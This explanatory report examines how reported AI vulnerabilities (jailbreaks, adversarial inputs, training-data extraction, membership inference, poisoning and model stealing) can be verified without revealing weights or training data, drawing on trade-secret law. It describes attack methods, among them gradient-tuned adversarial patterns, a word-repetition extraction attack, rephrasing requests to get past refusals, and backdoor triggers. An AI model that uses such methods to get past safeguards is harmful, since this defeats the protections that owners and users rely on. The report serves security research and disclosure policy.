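# Verifying AI vulnerabilities without disclosing the model or its training data

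## What is an AI vulnerability, and what does it take to verify one?

An AI vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make an AI system break a rule it should follow. For example, a chatbot might give out instructions that its maker forbids, or a language model might print a private address from its training data. When someone reports such a weakness, somebody has to check whether the report is true. They can often check a report about ordinary software by installing the program and trying it. But the decisive evidence about many AI systems is in files that a company keeps secret, so they need a way to check the report without revealing those files.

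Three parties have a stake in how an AI vulnerability is verified. The owner is the organization that holds the model and its training data and wants to keep them secret. The finder is the person or group that reports the vulnerability. The verifier is whoever the report has to convince: a coordinator, a regulator, a court, a customer or the public.

### Models, weights and access

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a label. Programmers write its general layout, called the architecture, but its behaviour comes from its weights. These are numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that a training program adjusts repeatedly until the function fits a large body of examples, called the training data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that because models are shaped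 by data rather than a programmer's logic, their flaws are harder to pin down precisely, though they can be easy to exploit.

Chat models also usually generate text with some randomness. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a harmless answer one time and a prohibited one the next, even when nothing has changed. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

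*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the training algorithm, the trained model it produces, and the system around the model, which includes the software that prepares the model's inputs and monitors its behaviour. A flaw can be in any of these. In a chat product, the surrounding system typically has a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before the user's words), input and output filters, and sometimes tools such as web search.

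Someone with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and read outputs, while someone with white-box access can also read its weights and internal computations. Spring and colleagues prefer the terms "query-access" and "full-access", and describe full access as the ability to load the model into a controlled environment and inspect or modify its components. They note that in special cases, an attacker with only query access can rebuild a model to machine precision by choosing queries carefully.

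### Six kinds of attack

- An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has altered so that the model gets it wrong, such as a printed T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two person-detecting models.
- A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a chat model to produce something its owner has trained or instructed it to refuse.
- *Training-data extraction* makes a model output passages it memorised in training.
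- *Membership inference* works out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data.
- *Poisoning* corrupts the training data so that the trained model misbehaves, sometimes only when a trigger appears (a *backdoor*).
- *Model stealing* copies a model's weights or its behaviour without permission, usually by way of many queries.

Other lists group AI weaknesses differently. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds that there is still no widely accepted standard for classifying them, although ordinary software has had one for years.

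### Why the usual definition fits awkwardly

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws, broadly defines a vulnerability on its *Vulnerability* page as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". The CVE Program, which runs the international catalogue of publicly known security flaws and gives each one an identifier, uses the same wording. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, also mention weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

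CERT/CC's wording doesn't mention code, so a model can qualify, but it is harder to tell when a model has violated the policy. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The attacker either gets control or does not, and a programmer can point to the faulty line. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that a model has no such clear boundary between an exploited and an unexploited state, and its users expect it to make some mistakes. In the paper's example of a spam filter, a report that one junk message got through is close to useless, and even thousands of missed messages may call for nothing more than new training data, whereas an easy method for getting past the filter is a real finding.

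A policy can be written as an error rate. Cattell and colleagues imagine a malware detector whose owner promises a false-alarm rate of 0.001 and a miss rate of 0.1. If an attacker can produce at will the otherwise rare inputs that the detector gets wrong, the detector no longer meets those rates, which violates the policy. Spring and colleagues propose a similar reading, but concede that "stochastic policies can be difficult for security analysts to reason about". Some rules allow no failures, so a single breach violates them.

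AI vulnerabilities are also difficult to repair, because the owner may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. In 2020, Spring and colleagues argued that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. On that view, every released model would have had a permanently open entry in the vulnerability catalogue.

*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that models mostly should not have CVE entries. It classes memorised data and susceptibility to adversarial inputs as statistical properties that all models have. It compares them to a database answering a malicious query as designed, where the fault lies with the application that let the query through. It makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned weights. According to CVE Board minutes, the programme's AI working group also places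 most problems in applications. The CVE rules advise against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, and a model's owner could well invoke this advice for a safety filter that lets some harmful content through. But the rules also forbid deciding a case solely on the ground that the technology is AI.

NVIDIA has a point about filing, because an identifier that applies to every model on the market doesn't show which one to patch. But whether a particular report is true is a separate question. A customer who bought a chat model on the promise that it refuses certain requests wants to know whether it does, whatever the failure is called. Companies' own policies are also more accommodating than NVIDIA's position suggests. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure rules, found eligibility rates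 above 80% for poisoning, model extraction and inference attacks. It also found seven vendors that exclude an "attack" if it results from expected model behaviour, so a finder who wants a report considered should state exactly which rule the model broke.

### A claim that someone can check

Suppose a company offers a chat model and publishes a rule that the model will not give instructions for building a weapon. A finder writes a prompt template, which is a fixed passage of text with a gap for a request, and reports that the model gives a prohibited answer in 30% of runs when the gap contains a weapon request. A report that said only "I jailbroke your chatbot" would give a verifier almost nothing to test. The finder's more specific report becomes a vulnerability claim once it names five things.

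| Part | What it pins down | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | The exact model version | The company's chat model, version 3.2 |
| *a* | The attack, and what counts as one attempt | The template with a weapon request in the gap, sent once per run |
| *P* | The rule, and the test for a breach | No instructions for building a weapon; a written grading guide decides |
| *p* | The success rate | 0.30 |
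| *c* | The conditions: settings, system prompt, tools | Default temperature, the company's standard system prompt, no tools |

Write *V*(*y*) = 1 if the output *y* breaks rule *P*, and 0 if it does not. The claim is then

$$\Pr[\,V(M(a,c)) = 1\,] \ge p$$

where the probability runs over the model's random draws and over any randomness in the attack. The sign is "at least" because a true rate of 40% would hardly embarrass a finder who said 30%.

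A claim that leaves out any of the five parts, such as the model version, is ambiguous. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that a useful report needs the model, its version, the user's location and the channel the user reached it through (a website, a programming interface or someone else's product), but most of the forms have a dedicated field only for the model's name.

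The attack has to be defined just as carefully, because the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the stated effect) depends on what counts as an attempt. If the finder counts ten sends of the template as one attempt, and at least one hit as a success, an attack that works on 30% of sends has a 97% success rate (1 − 0.7¹⁰, if the runs are independent).

The rule depends on the model, so the same output can be a flaw in one and normal in another. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama 2, whose purpose and limits were documented extensively, with a model from the French company Mistral that other developers were to adapt and build into their own systems. The Mistral model's documentation was sparse, which leaves much less to judge it against. The result also depends on how the outputs are graded. In the same transcripts, a grader who counts every partial answer as a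 breach might find a breach rate of 30%, while one who requires complete, working instructions might find 5%.

### Four things a verifier may want to know

The least demanding claim is that the attack worked once. A single genuine transcript proves this, though a screenshot is easy to forge. If the rule tolerates no failures, the verifier needs nothing further. For the chat model, the verifier learns little from one success. An attack that succeeds in 1% of runs has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries, so a finder who keeps trying a weak attack can show the same transcript as a finder with a strong one.

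To learn that the attack works at rate *p*, the verifier needs many runs and assurance that nobody cherry-picked them. Cattell and colleagues worry that a finder's samples may be biased, and that an owner may reject a valid report on "unverifiable statistical grounds", insisting that the system is operating within its normal error rate.

The verifier must also establish that the attack works on the deployed model, the one customers use, because even accurate results from a different model do not show whether the product is vulnerable. Most consumer models run on their owners' servers, where users cannot see which version they are using and behaviour can change from day to day as the owner updates the model. An owner could also pass the test with a different model from the one named in the claim, which is called model substitution.

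Last, the verifier may want to know that a fix removed the vulnerability. Here the owner makes the claim and the finder doubts it. No finite number of failed attacks can show that the attack's success rate is exactly zero, so the owner has to claim that the rate is below a ceiling, such as 1%. The owner also has to specify which variants of the attack the ceiling covers, since blocking one exact template may leave a reworded one working. Once the owner has changed the model, the finder can no longer reproduce the original behaviour, and a later version may bring it back. Cattell and colleagues therefore want the reporting system to keep the original samples and rerun them periodically.

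Outsiders may have little information for checking whether an AI vulnerability has been fixed. A 2019 entry in the CVE catalogue about Face ID, Apple's face-recognition lock, gives the remedy as "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple had released no details when Spring and colleagues discussed the case a year later, so its customers had only the company's word that the repair worked.

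### Distrust, and what a commitment does about it

The owner may suspect the finder of exaggerating or using the report as a pretext to get access to the weights. The finder may suspect that the owner will quietly patch the model and say the attack never worked, or take the details and pay nothing. A verifier has reason to doubt what either party says, and they may doubt that the verifier can keep a secret. Cattell and colleagues conclude that an owner should not have sole say over whether a flaw exists, especially when nobody else can check.

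A commitment can settle one of these disputes, whether somebody swapped the evidence after the fact. It is a short published value that fixes hidden data, so that nobody can change the data later without detection. A commitment is usually built with a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, changing one digit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. The company with the chat model would use a commitment as follows.

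1. It puts everything that defines version 3.2 into one file *W*: the weights, the architecture, the system prompt and the settings.
2. It draws a long random number *s*, the salt.
3. It joins the two and computes the hash, *h* = *H*(*s* ‖ *W*).
4. It publishes *h* with the date, and keeps *s* and *W* to itself.
5. If a dispute arises, it gives *s* and *W* to a verifier whom it has agreed to trust. The verifier recomputes the hash and compares the result with *h*.

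A match shows that *W* is the file the company held on the day it published *h*. The company cannot present a patched model as the old one, because it would need a second file with the same hash. This depends on the hash function staying sound. MD5, once a standard choice, has an entry in the CVE catalogue because researchers learned to construct different files with the same hash.

Without the salt, anyone who could guess the file could confirm the guess by hashing it and looking for a match. Nobody will guess billions of weights, but someone might well guess a short prompt, a single training record or a yes-or-no test result. A long salt makes such guesses infeasible to check. Finders can also publish a salted hash of the template, so that they can later prove they had it on that date without revealing anything about it until then.

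A commitment does not show that *W* is the model behind the company's website, or that the attack works on *W*. In the simple form above, the company can open the commitment only by handing over the file it wanted to keep secret. Testing a committed model while the file stays hidden also requires a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. An enclave is a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read.

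## Why does reproducing an attack usually require the model or its data?

To reproduce an attack, a verifier needs a system to run it on and a way to tell whether it worked. For a jailbreak of a public chat service, anyone with an account has both. They can send the prompt and check whether the answer breaks the service's rules. They don't need the weights or the training data, because instructions for building a weapon break the rules regardless of where the model learned them. The verifier still has to know which version was attacked and repeat the test, since the service may have changed and each answer is randomly sampled.

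Most other attacks are harder to check. When a model outputs an address, only a search of the training data can show whether the address is real or invented. Anyone can see whether a model misclassified an altered photograph, but the result means little unless the verifier tested the right model.

### Adversarial inputs

To build an adversarial input, an attacker usually starts from the loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong. During training, a program lowers the loss by adjusting the weights while the examples stay fixed. The attacker does the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and changing the input to raise the loss. The gradient shows which changes will help. For a photograph, it is a list with one number per pixel, giving how fast the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises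 the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta, x_t, y)$$

Here *x*ₜ is the input after *t* steps, *y* is the correct answer, *θ* is the set of weights, *ℓ* is the loss and *η* sets the step size. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute the gradient, works backwards through every layer of the model, so it requires the weights. Spring and colleagues note that attackers can also use queries alone, but they then have to learn from the model's answers what they could have calculated with the weights.

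A simple example shows why an attack built for one version of a model may fail on another. Suppose a person detector looks at two pixels and computes the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, where a high score means "person". The gradient of the score is (2, −1), so an attacker lowers the first pixel by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.1, which cuts the score by 0.5. After retraining, the detector computes *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ instead. The same change now moves the score by −0.2 + 0.2 = 0, so the attack has no effect. Real models have far more weights and tend to be more alike than these two, so attacks on one often partly work on another.

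The T-shirt that hid its wearer from two person detectors carried over badly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, first filmed people moving about in a shirt with a printed checkerboard, which let them measure how the cloth creased. This gave them 2,003 frames from 40 short videos. They then placed a digital pattern on the shirt in every frame and used backpropagation to find the pattern *δ* that minimised

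$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(x'_i)\big] + \lambda\, g(\delta)$$

where *M* is the number of frames and *x′ᵢ* is frame *i* with the pattern on the shirt. The average over *t* covers random changes in creases, lighting and viewing angle, so that the pattern would survive being worn. For a detector called YOLOv2, *f* is the highest probability that the detector gives to any "person" in the frame. The last term penalises patterns that aren't smooth.

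Xu and colleagues' digital pattern hid the wearer from the detector YOLOv2 in 74% of test frames, and their printed shirt did so in 57%. The figures for a second detector, Faster R-CNN, were 61% and 47%. But a digital pattern designed on one detector worked on the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. A failed rerun on the wrong model is therefore poor evidence against the finder. These results don't show how much an update would weaken an attack, because two detectors of different designs are a harsher test than two versions of one detector.

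Reproducing an attack also depends on the test conditions. The printed pattern worked well up to about four metres from the camera and 20 degrees off centre. Beyond seven metres the camera could not capture it clearly, so a verifier who tested it at that distance would reject a true claim.

In 2020, Spring and colleagues used Xu and colleagues' T-shirt attack to explore what would happen if a trained model got its own CVE entry. Xu and colleagues had released no code and had not specified exactly which trained models they attacked. Spring and colleagues inferred from the paper that at least two public models were vulnerable: the Faster R-CNN in the torchvision software library and the YOLOv2 in the darknet library, both trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled images. The inference is plausible, but they report no test of it. "Faster R-CNN" is also the name of a whole family of models.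 Its creators released versions in MATLAB and Python, and there are versions for several other programming frameworks. A verifier could at least have tried the likely candidates one by one because these models were all public, but could not do that with a secret model.

A verifier who has the finished attack pattern and query access to the exact model version can test the pattern without seeing the weights. The weights matter when the owner claims to have fixed the problem. Retraining changes the gradients, so the old pattern may well fail on the new model even if that model is just as easy to fool. To find out whether the fix worked, the verifier has to tune a new attack to the new model, and the most direct way to do that is with its weights.

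### Training-data extraction

Suppose a chatbot prints a name, an email address and a phone number. This is a leak if the details come from a real person's record in the training data but not if the model made them up, and the text looks the same in both cases.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), which describes the best-known attack of this kind, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues began with nine models whose training data was public, so they could check every output. They generated a billion tokens (fragments of text) from each model and counted an extraction only if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared word for word in the training set. They chose that length to avoid counting accidental overlap. In news articles written after the largest public training datasets were compiled, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations,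 and they doubled that figure to be safe.

They could not do this for ChatGPT, because OpenAI keeps its training data secret. Instead they merged four public datasets into nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and searched that for ChatGPT's output. They attacked ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word, such as "poem", forever. After a few hundred repetitions the model drifted into other text, some of which it had memorised. With $200 of queries they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages that matched the web text. A match is good evidence that the passage, or a copy of it, was in the training data, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance. It is not proof, since it directly shows only that the passage was on the web.

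A missing match is much weaker evidence. When Nasr and colleagues searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150 on the web, while their own collection contained only 70. They estimated that doubling the collection would turn up about 20% more. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8% had details that matched the collection. The model may have invented the rest, or the collection may have lacked their source, and an outsider can't tell which. A web search can't find a private email or hospital record that was never online, but leaks of this kind probably do the most harm. To confirm one, a verifier needs the model owner's data or the victim's own copy.

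An owner can also miss memorised text by testing the wrong model. A common test gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it continues word for word. Nasr and colleagues tried this on the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT with a different attack. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them exactly, while a related OpenAI model with no conversational training completed 75%. An owner who ran only the common test on its chat model could therefore honestly report that the model had memorised almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to evaluate the chat model's privacy without access to the base model, which the company had trained further to make the chatbot.

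Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) later worked around the secrecy in *Extracting books from production language models* by starting from text they already had. They gave four commercial models the opening of a book, asked for the next words exactly as printed, and kept asking for more. They then compared the output with the book, counting only long stretches that matched nearly word for word. One run recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after the researchers tried 258 altered versions of the request to get past its refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% and Grok 3 produced 70.3% without a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%.

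The first three figures are enough to conclude that those models had memorised the book, even without a training file. But the method works only for text that the verifier already suspects and has a copy of. A low score is also hard to interpret. Most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, which could mean that the model's owner never used the book, the model had not memorised it, or the safeguards held. Ahmed and colleagues notified the companies in September 2025. Ninety days later they reran the attack through the same public interfaces and found that it still worked on some of the systems.

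### Membership inference

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that membership inference can work with only black-box access, on classifiers trained through commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. Many attacks measure the model's loss on a record and conclude that the record was in the training data if the loss is unusually low, because models tend to do better on examples they were trained on. The attack outputs only a yes or no, so to check it, a verifier needs the ground truth, a reliable list of what was in the training data and what wasn't.

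Researchers usually get the ground truth by training the model themselves. Someone who attacks a commercial model can't do that, so they might argue instead that their attack rarely gives a false alarm. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an outsider has no sound way to show this for a large commercial model. The number at issue is the false-positive rate, which is how often the attack would answer "yes" if the owner had not used the record. Let *D*₀ be the training set without the record *x*, let *T*(*f*, *x*) be whatever the attack measures on a model *f*, and let *S* be the set of results that it counts as "yes". Then

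$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\big]$$

The probability is taken over training runs. To estimate it directly, someone would train many models on *D*₀, each with its own random choices, and count how often the attack wrongly answered "yes". An outsider has only one finished model, which may have been trained on *x*. They don't know what else is in *D*₀, and even if they did, they couldn't afford to train large models repeatedly.

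Researchers have tried to get round this in three ways, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with all of them.

1. *Testing the attack on newer records.* An article written after the owner collected its data can't be in the training set, so any "yes" is a false alarm. But newer articles cover newer events, and the attack may be responding to the date. The model may also behave oddly on the disputed record alone. Zhang and colleagues imagine models that, without having seen *x*, have a low loss on it half the time, and a high loss on every other unseen record. Tests on the other records would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate for *x* is 50%.
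2. *Comparing records from just before and just after the cutoff date.* This mostly removes the difference in age, but it helps only with material published close to the cutoff. The owner may have copied that particular website a year earlier, in which case neither group was in the training set. Some owners also add data after the official cutoff.
3. *Comparing a published text with unpublished drafts.* Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained only on Wikipedia would still have a lower loss on the real book than on the Leo Osborne version, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. The attack would wrongly conclude that the owner had used the book.

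Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the attacks often misclassified records as training data when those records closely resembled one in the training set. The paper describes an auditor who presents a positive result in court, and an accused company that discredits it by running the same attack on similar records.

A recent experiment largely supports Zhang and colleagues. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) examined OLMo 2, a language model whose developers published its training data. Inferring whether an individual document was in that data worked better for short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, provided that comparable posts from outside the training set were available. Other kinds of text also left a signal, but at any useful threshold the error rate was too high to accuse anyone over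 a single document. When the researchers also had a model that differed only in not having been trained on the material, their test needed just 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a commercial model, practically only the owner could train that second model. The negative findings cover only the attacks tested, and someone may develop a better attack, but anyone using it would still have to show how often it gives false alarms.

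Zhang and colleagues do accept some evidence from outsiders. One kind is a long passage extracted word for word, as with the books. Another is a canary, a random string that a publisher hides in a web page before the owner collects it. The publisher draws the string from a set of possibilities *X* and later ranks every string in *X* by the model's loss. If the owner did not train on the page, the hidden string is no more likely than any other to be among the *k* lowest, so

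$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|X|}$$

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the hidden number ranks among the lowest ten million, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The publisher doesn't need a second model, because they chose the number at random and nothing else on the web depended on it. Publishers can also watermark their text. They use a secret random key to choose which words to favour, then later test whether the model favours the same words.

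Canaries and watermarks help only people who planted them before training. A patient who suspects afterwards that a model was trained on their medical record has neither. Ranking canaries also requires the probabilities the model assigns to text, and the services that Ahmed and colleagues attacked did not supply these.

The owner also has trouble proving its side. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers an owner who wants to rebut a claim that a particular record was in the training data, when both the model and its dataset are proprietary. Showing a verifier a dataset without the record would not be enough, since the owner could have deleted the record first. The owner would also have to prove that the model was trained on that dataset.

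### Poisoning

Suppose a finder reports a backdoor that makes a chat model break its rules in 90% of runs when the prompt contains the phrase "marble lantern", and in 1% of runs otherwise. A verifier who knows the phrase can confirm this by sending the same requests with and without it, but can't tell from the results whether anybody poisoned the training data. The association might be an accident of the data, or somebody might have altered the weights after training. Spring and colleagues mention backdoors in publicly released models and tampering while a customer downloads a model. In those cases, the original training data could be clean.

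To show that poisoned data caused the behaviour, the verifier would look for suspicious records in the training set, remove them, retrain the model in the same way and check whether the phrase still triggered the behaviour. Training is partly random, so one retrained model might differ by chance, and the verifier would ideally train several. This is too expensive for a large language model, unless the poison entered in a short final stage of training that somebody can afford to repeat. Testing a smaller model is cheaper, but it may react differently to the poison.

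How much of this work is worth doing depends on what the verifier has to decide. A customer choosing whether to use the chatbot needs to know only that the phrase works. A court deciding who is responsible needs to know the cause, as does an owner deciding which data supplier to drop. Attackers can also fake the effect. Spring and colleagues describe an attacker who corrupts the benchmark data, the examples an owner uses to monitor a model, so that a sound model seems to be getting worse. A verifier who relied on the same benchmark would wrongly confirm that the model was at fault.

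### Model stealing

A finder who claims to have copied a model can hand over the copy, but on its own it shows only that they have a model. The verifier has to compare it with the original. If the claim is about behaviour, they can send the same *n* inputs to the original *M* and the copy *M̂*, and compute the share on which the two agree:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{M}(x_i) = M(x_i)\big]$$

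Query access is enough to test whether one model was copied from another, but the choice of inputs matters. Two unrelated classifiers that are each right on 95% of a set of photographs must agree on at least 90% of them, so high agreement on easy photographs is weak evidence of copying. Inputs on which unrelated models tend to disagree are more informative.

If the finder claims to have recovered the actual weights, someone has to compare them with the owner's file. Even a perfect copy may not match number for number, because swapping two units within a layer, together with their connections, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Whoever compares the two sets therefore has to align them first, which requires access to both. When researchers extracted part of a production language model, they needed its owner to confirm the result.

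### When the weights are public

Some developers publish their models' weights, so a verifier can load the exact version that the finder named, compute its gradients and repeat an attack as often as they like. This removes most of the difficulty with adversarial inputs. But Ahmed and colleagues point out that results on open-weight models don't automatically carry over to commercial services, which have extra safeguards.

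Publishing a model's weights does not reveal its training data. Nasr and colleagues call models with public weights but undisclosed training data "semi-closed", and they had to check these models' outputs against their own collection of web text, as they did with ChatGPT. They found about 1.3 million distinct memorised sequences in Mistral 7B and about 100,000 in Falcon 7B, a model of similar size. Part of the gap might have arisen because their collection resembled Mistral's training data more closely than Falcon's, though they thought the gap too wide for that to be the whole explanation. They avoided this uncertainty with Pythia, a family of models whose developers also published the training data. Even with Pythia, measuring the false-positive rate of a membership attack on one particular record would require training new models without that record.

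The last column of the table gives the circumstances in which an outsider can check each attack without the owner's help.

| Attack | To rerun it | To know that it succeeded | When an outsider can check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Query access to the same version and settings | The rule and a grading guide | The service is public, or the weights are |
| Adversarial input | For a finished input, query access to the exact version; for a newly tuned one, usually the weights | The correct answer for that input | The exact version is public |
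| Training-data extraction | Query access and the prompts | The training data, or another copy of the text | The passage is long and distinctive, and the verifier can find a copy |
| Membership inference | Query access, often including the model's probabilities | For one answer, the training data; for the false-positive rate, models trained without the record | Somebody planted a canary or watermark before training |
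| Poisoning | Query access and the trigger | For the effect, a comparison with and without the trigger; for the cause, the training data and often retraining | Only the effect is in dispute |
| Model stealing | Query access, often with a great many queries | For copied behaviour, the original's answers; for copied weights, the original weights | The claim is about behaviour and the original is open to queries |

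## What do owners risk by opening a model or its training data?

An owner could settle many disputes about a vulnerability by giving the verifier a copy of the weights and the training data, but most owners would refuse. The risk depends on the asset. A thief could start using stolen weights the same day, while leaked training data may mostly harm the people whose records it contains.

### Weights

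Weights are expensive to produce and cheap to copy. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes. Copying it over a fast data-centre connection of ten gigabits per second takes less than three minutes:

$$\frac{200\times10^{9}\ \text{bytes}\times 8\ \text{bits per byte}}{10\times10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}} = 160\ \text{seconds}$$

A thief with a model's weights can run the model, adapt it and profit from it without doing any research, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND. The weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

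An owner who gives out a model's weights can't take them back. While a model runs only on its owner's servers, the owner can replace a flawed version or cut off a customer. Anthropic, for example, banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Neither measure works once a copy is on somebody else's machine. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that once a model's weights are public, its safeguards are "effectively meaningless", because users can bypass them. A thief could also bypass the safeguards on stolen weights.

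Weights also let an attacker prepare in private. The owner of a hosted model can log an attacker's queries and close the account. With the weights, the attacker can compute gradients, try millions of variations offline and send only the finished attack to the public service. In the T-shirt experiment, digital patterns tuned on a detector's own weights worked several times as often as patterns tuned on a different detector, which gives a rough idea of the gain. The gap is probably larger than a thief's real advantage, since an attacker without the weights can often query the target itself.

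Some attacks don't require the model's weights, like the one that extracted most of a Harry Potter book through a public interface. But someone who has the weights and only wants harmful answers may not need a jailbreak, because they can remove the model's refusals from their own copy.

### Architecture, methods and system prompts

An owner's architecture and training methods are of little use to anyone without the computers, data and engineers to train a model, but a competitor who has these can apply what they learn to every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a competitor who gained sixteen months' worth of methods would need only a quarter as much computing for the same performance.

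Methods are harder to guard than weights because they can be short enough to remember. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, stealing the 200-gigabyte weight file would take more than 18 days, but the limit wouldn't stop someone who reads an idea off a screen and remembers it. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that some of the most important ideas in the field could leak through an overheard phone call. But outsiders can sometimes infer part of an architecture from a model's outputs and response times, so the owner may have less to hide than it thinks.

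A competitor who reads the system prompt gets instructions that the owner may have refined over months, and an attacker gets the exact wording of the restrictions to work around. But the model processes the prompt with every request, and users sometimes get the model to repeat it, so an owner would be unwise to make a product's safety depend on keeping the prompt secret.

### Training data

If a model was trained on hospital records, showing them to a verifier exposes patients' information to another person, even if the model itself never reveals it. The owner may also have licensed news articles under a contract that forbids sharing copies. The owner's methods for choosing and cleaning data have commercial value, and a list of the websites it collects from would help anyone who wanted to poison its next model.

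An inspector may also find something that gets the owner sued. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. An owner with similar files has a strong motive to keep inspectors out, even those looking for a backdoor.

### What trade-secret law requires

Trade-secret law can protect weights, methods and datasets, but only while they stay secret. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has a very similar test.

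The measures an owner takes to protect a trade secret must be reasonable but don't have to be perfect. An archived guide for prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, lists measures such as limiting access to people who need it, having employees sign confidentiality agreements and locking documents away. According to the guide, more valuable secrets need more protection, and information that any junior employee of a very large company could get at might not qualify as a trade secret. An owner that sent its weights to every finder who asked would struggle to meet this standard.

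An owner can show a trade secret to an outsider without losing legal protection. The U.S. Department of Justice cites courts that allowed disclosure to suppliers and other third parties for limited purposes, provided the owner took precautions such as a non-disclosure agreement. But the U.S. Supreme Court stated in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no obligation to keep it confidential loses the property right in it. The case concerned safety data that the chemical company Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. Quickly removing a secret posted online may not preserve protection, since at least one American court has held that even a brief anonymous posting can end it.

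The law gives an owner good reason to refuse a stranger who asks for the weights, but much less reason to refuse a verifier who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

Trade-secret law also generally doesn't stop people from testing a public product. United States law does not count reverse engineering as an "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret. EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets*, an official summary of the directive, lists testing a publicly available product as a lawful way to acquire a secret, unless the tester has a legal duty not to. Someone who finds a jailbreak through ordinary use has therefore probably not stolen a trade secret, though they may have broken the service's terms of use.

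### How real are the risks?

The best-documented form of copying is distillation, in which a developer sends a model ordinary queries and trains a new model on its answers. Just Security reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September 2026, three US agencies accused these companies and three others of similar campaigns. MeriTalk reports that those campaigns also targeted models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had claimed that such campaigns let foreign developers release seemingly comparable models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

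These figures and accusations come from the companies' competitors and a rival government, so they call for some caution. If they are even roughly right, well-funded organisations are working hard to copy leading models. But they did it without seeing any weights, so refusing a verifier would not have stopped them. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that someone could train a copycat model on published test outputs, but they consider the risk reduced for benchmark tests. A few thousand answers in a verifier's log would add little to 16 million exchanges.

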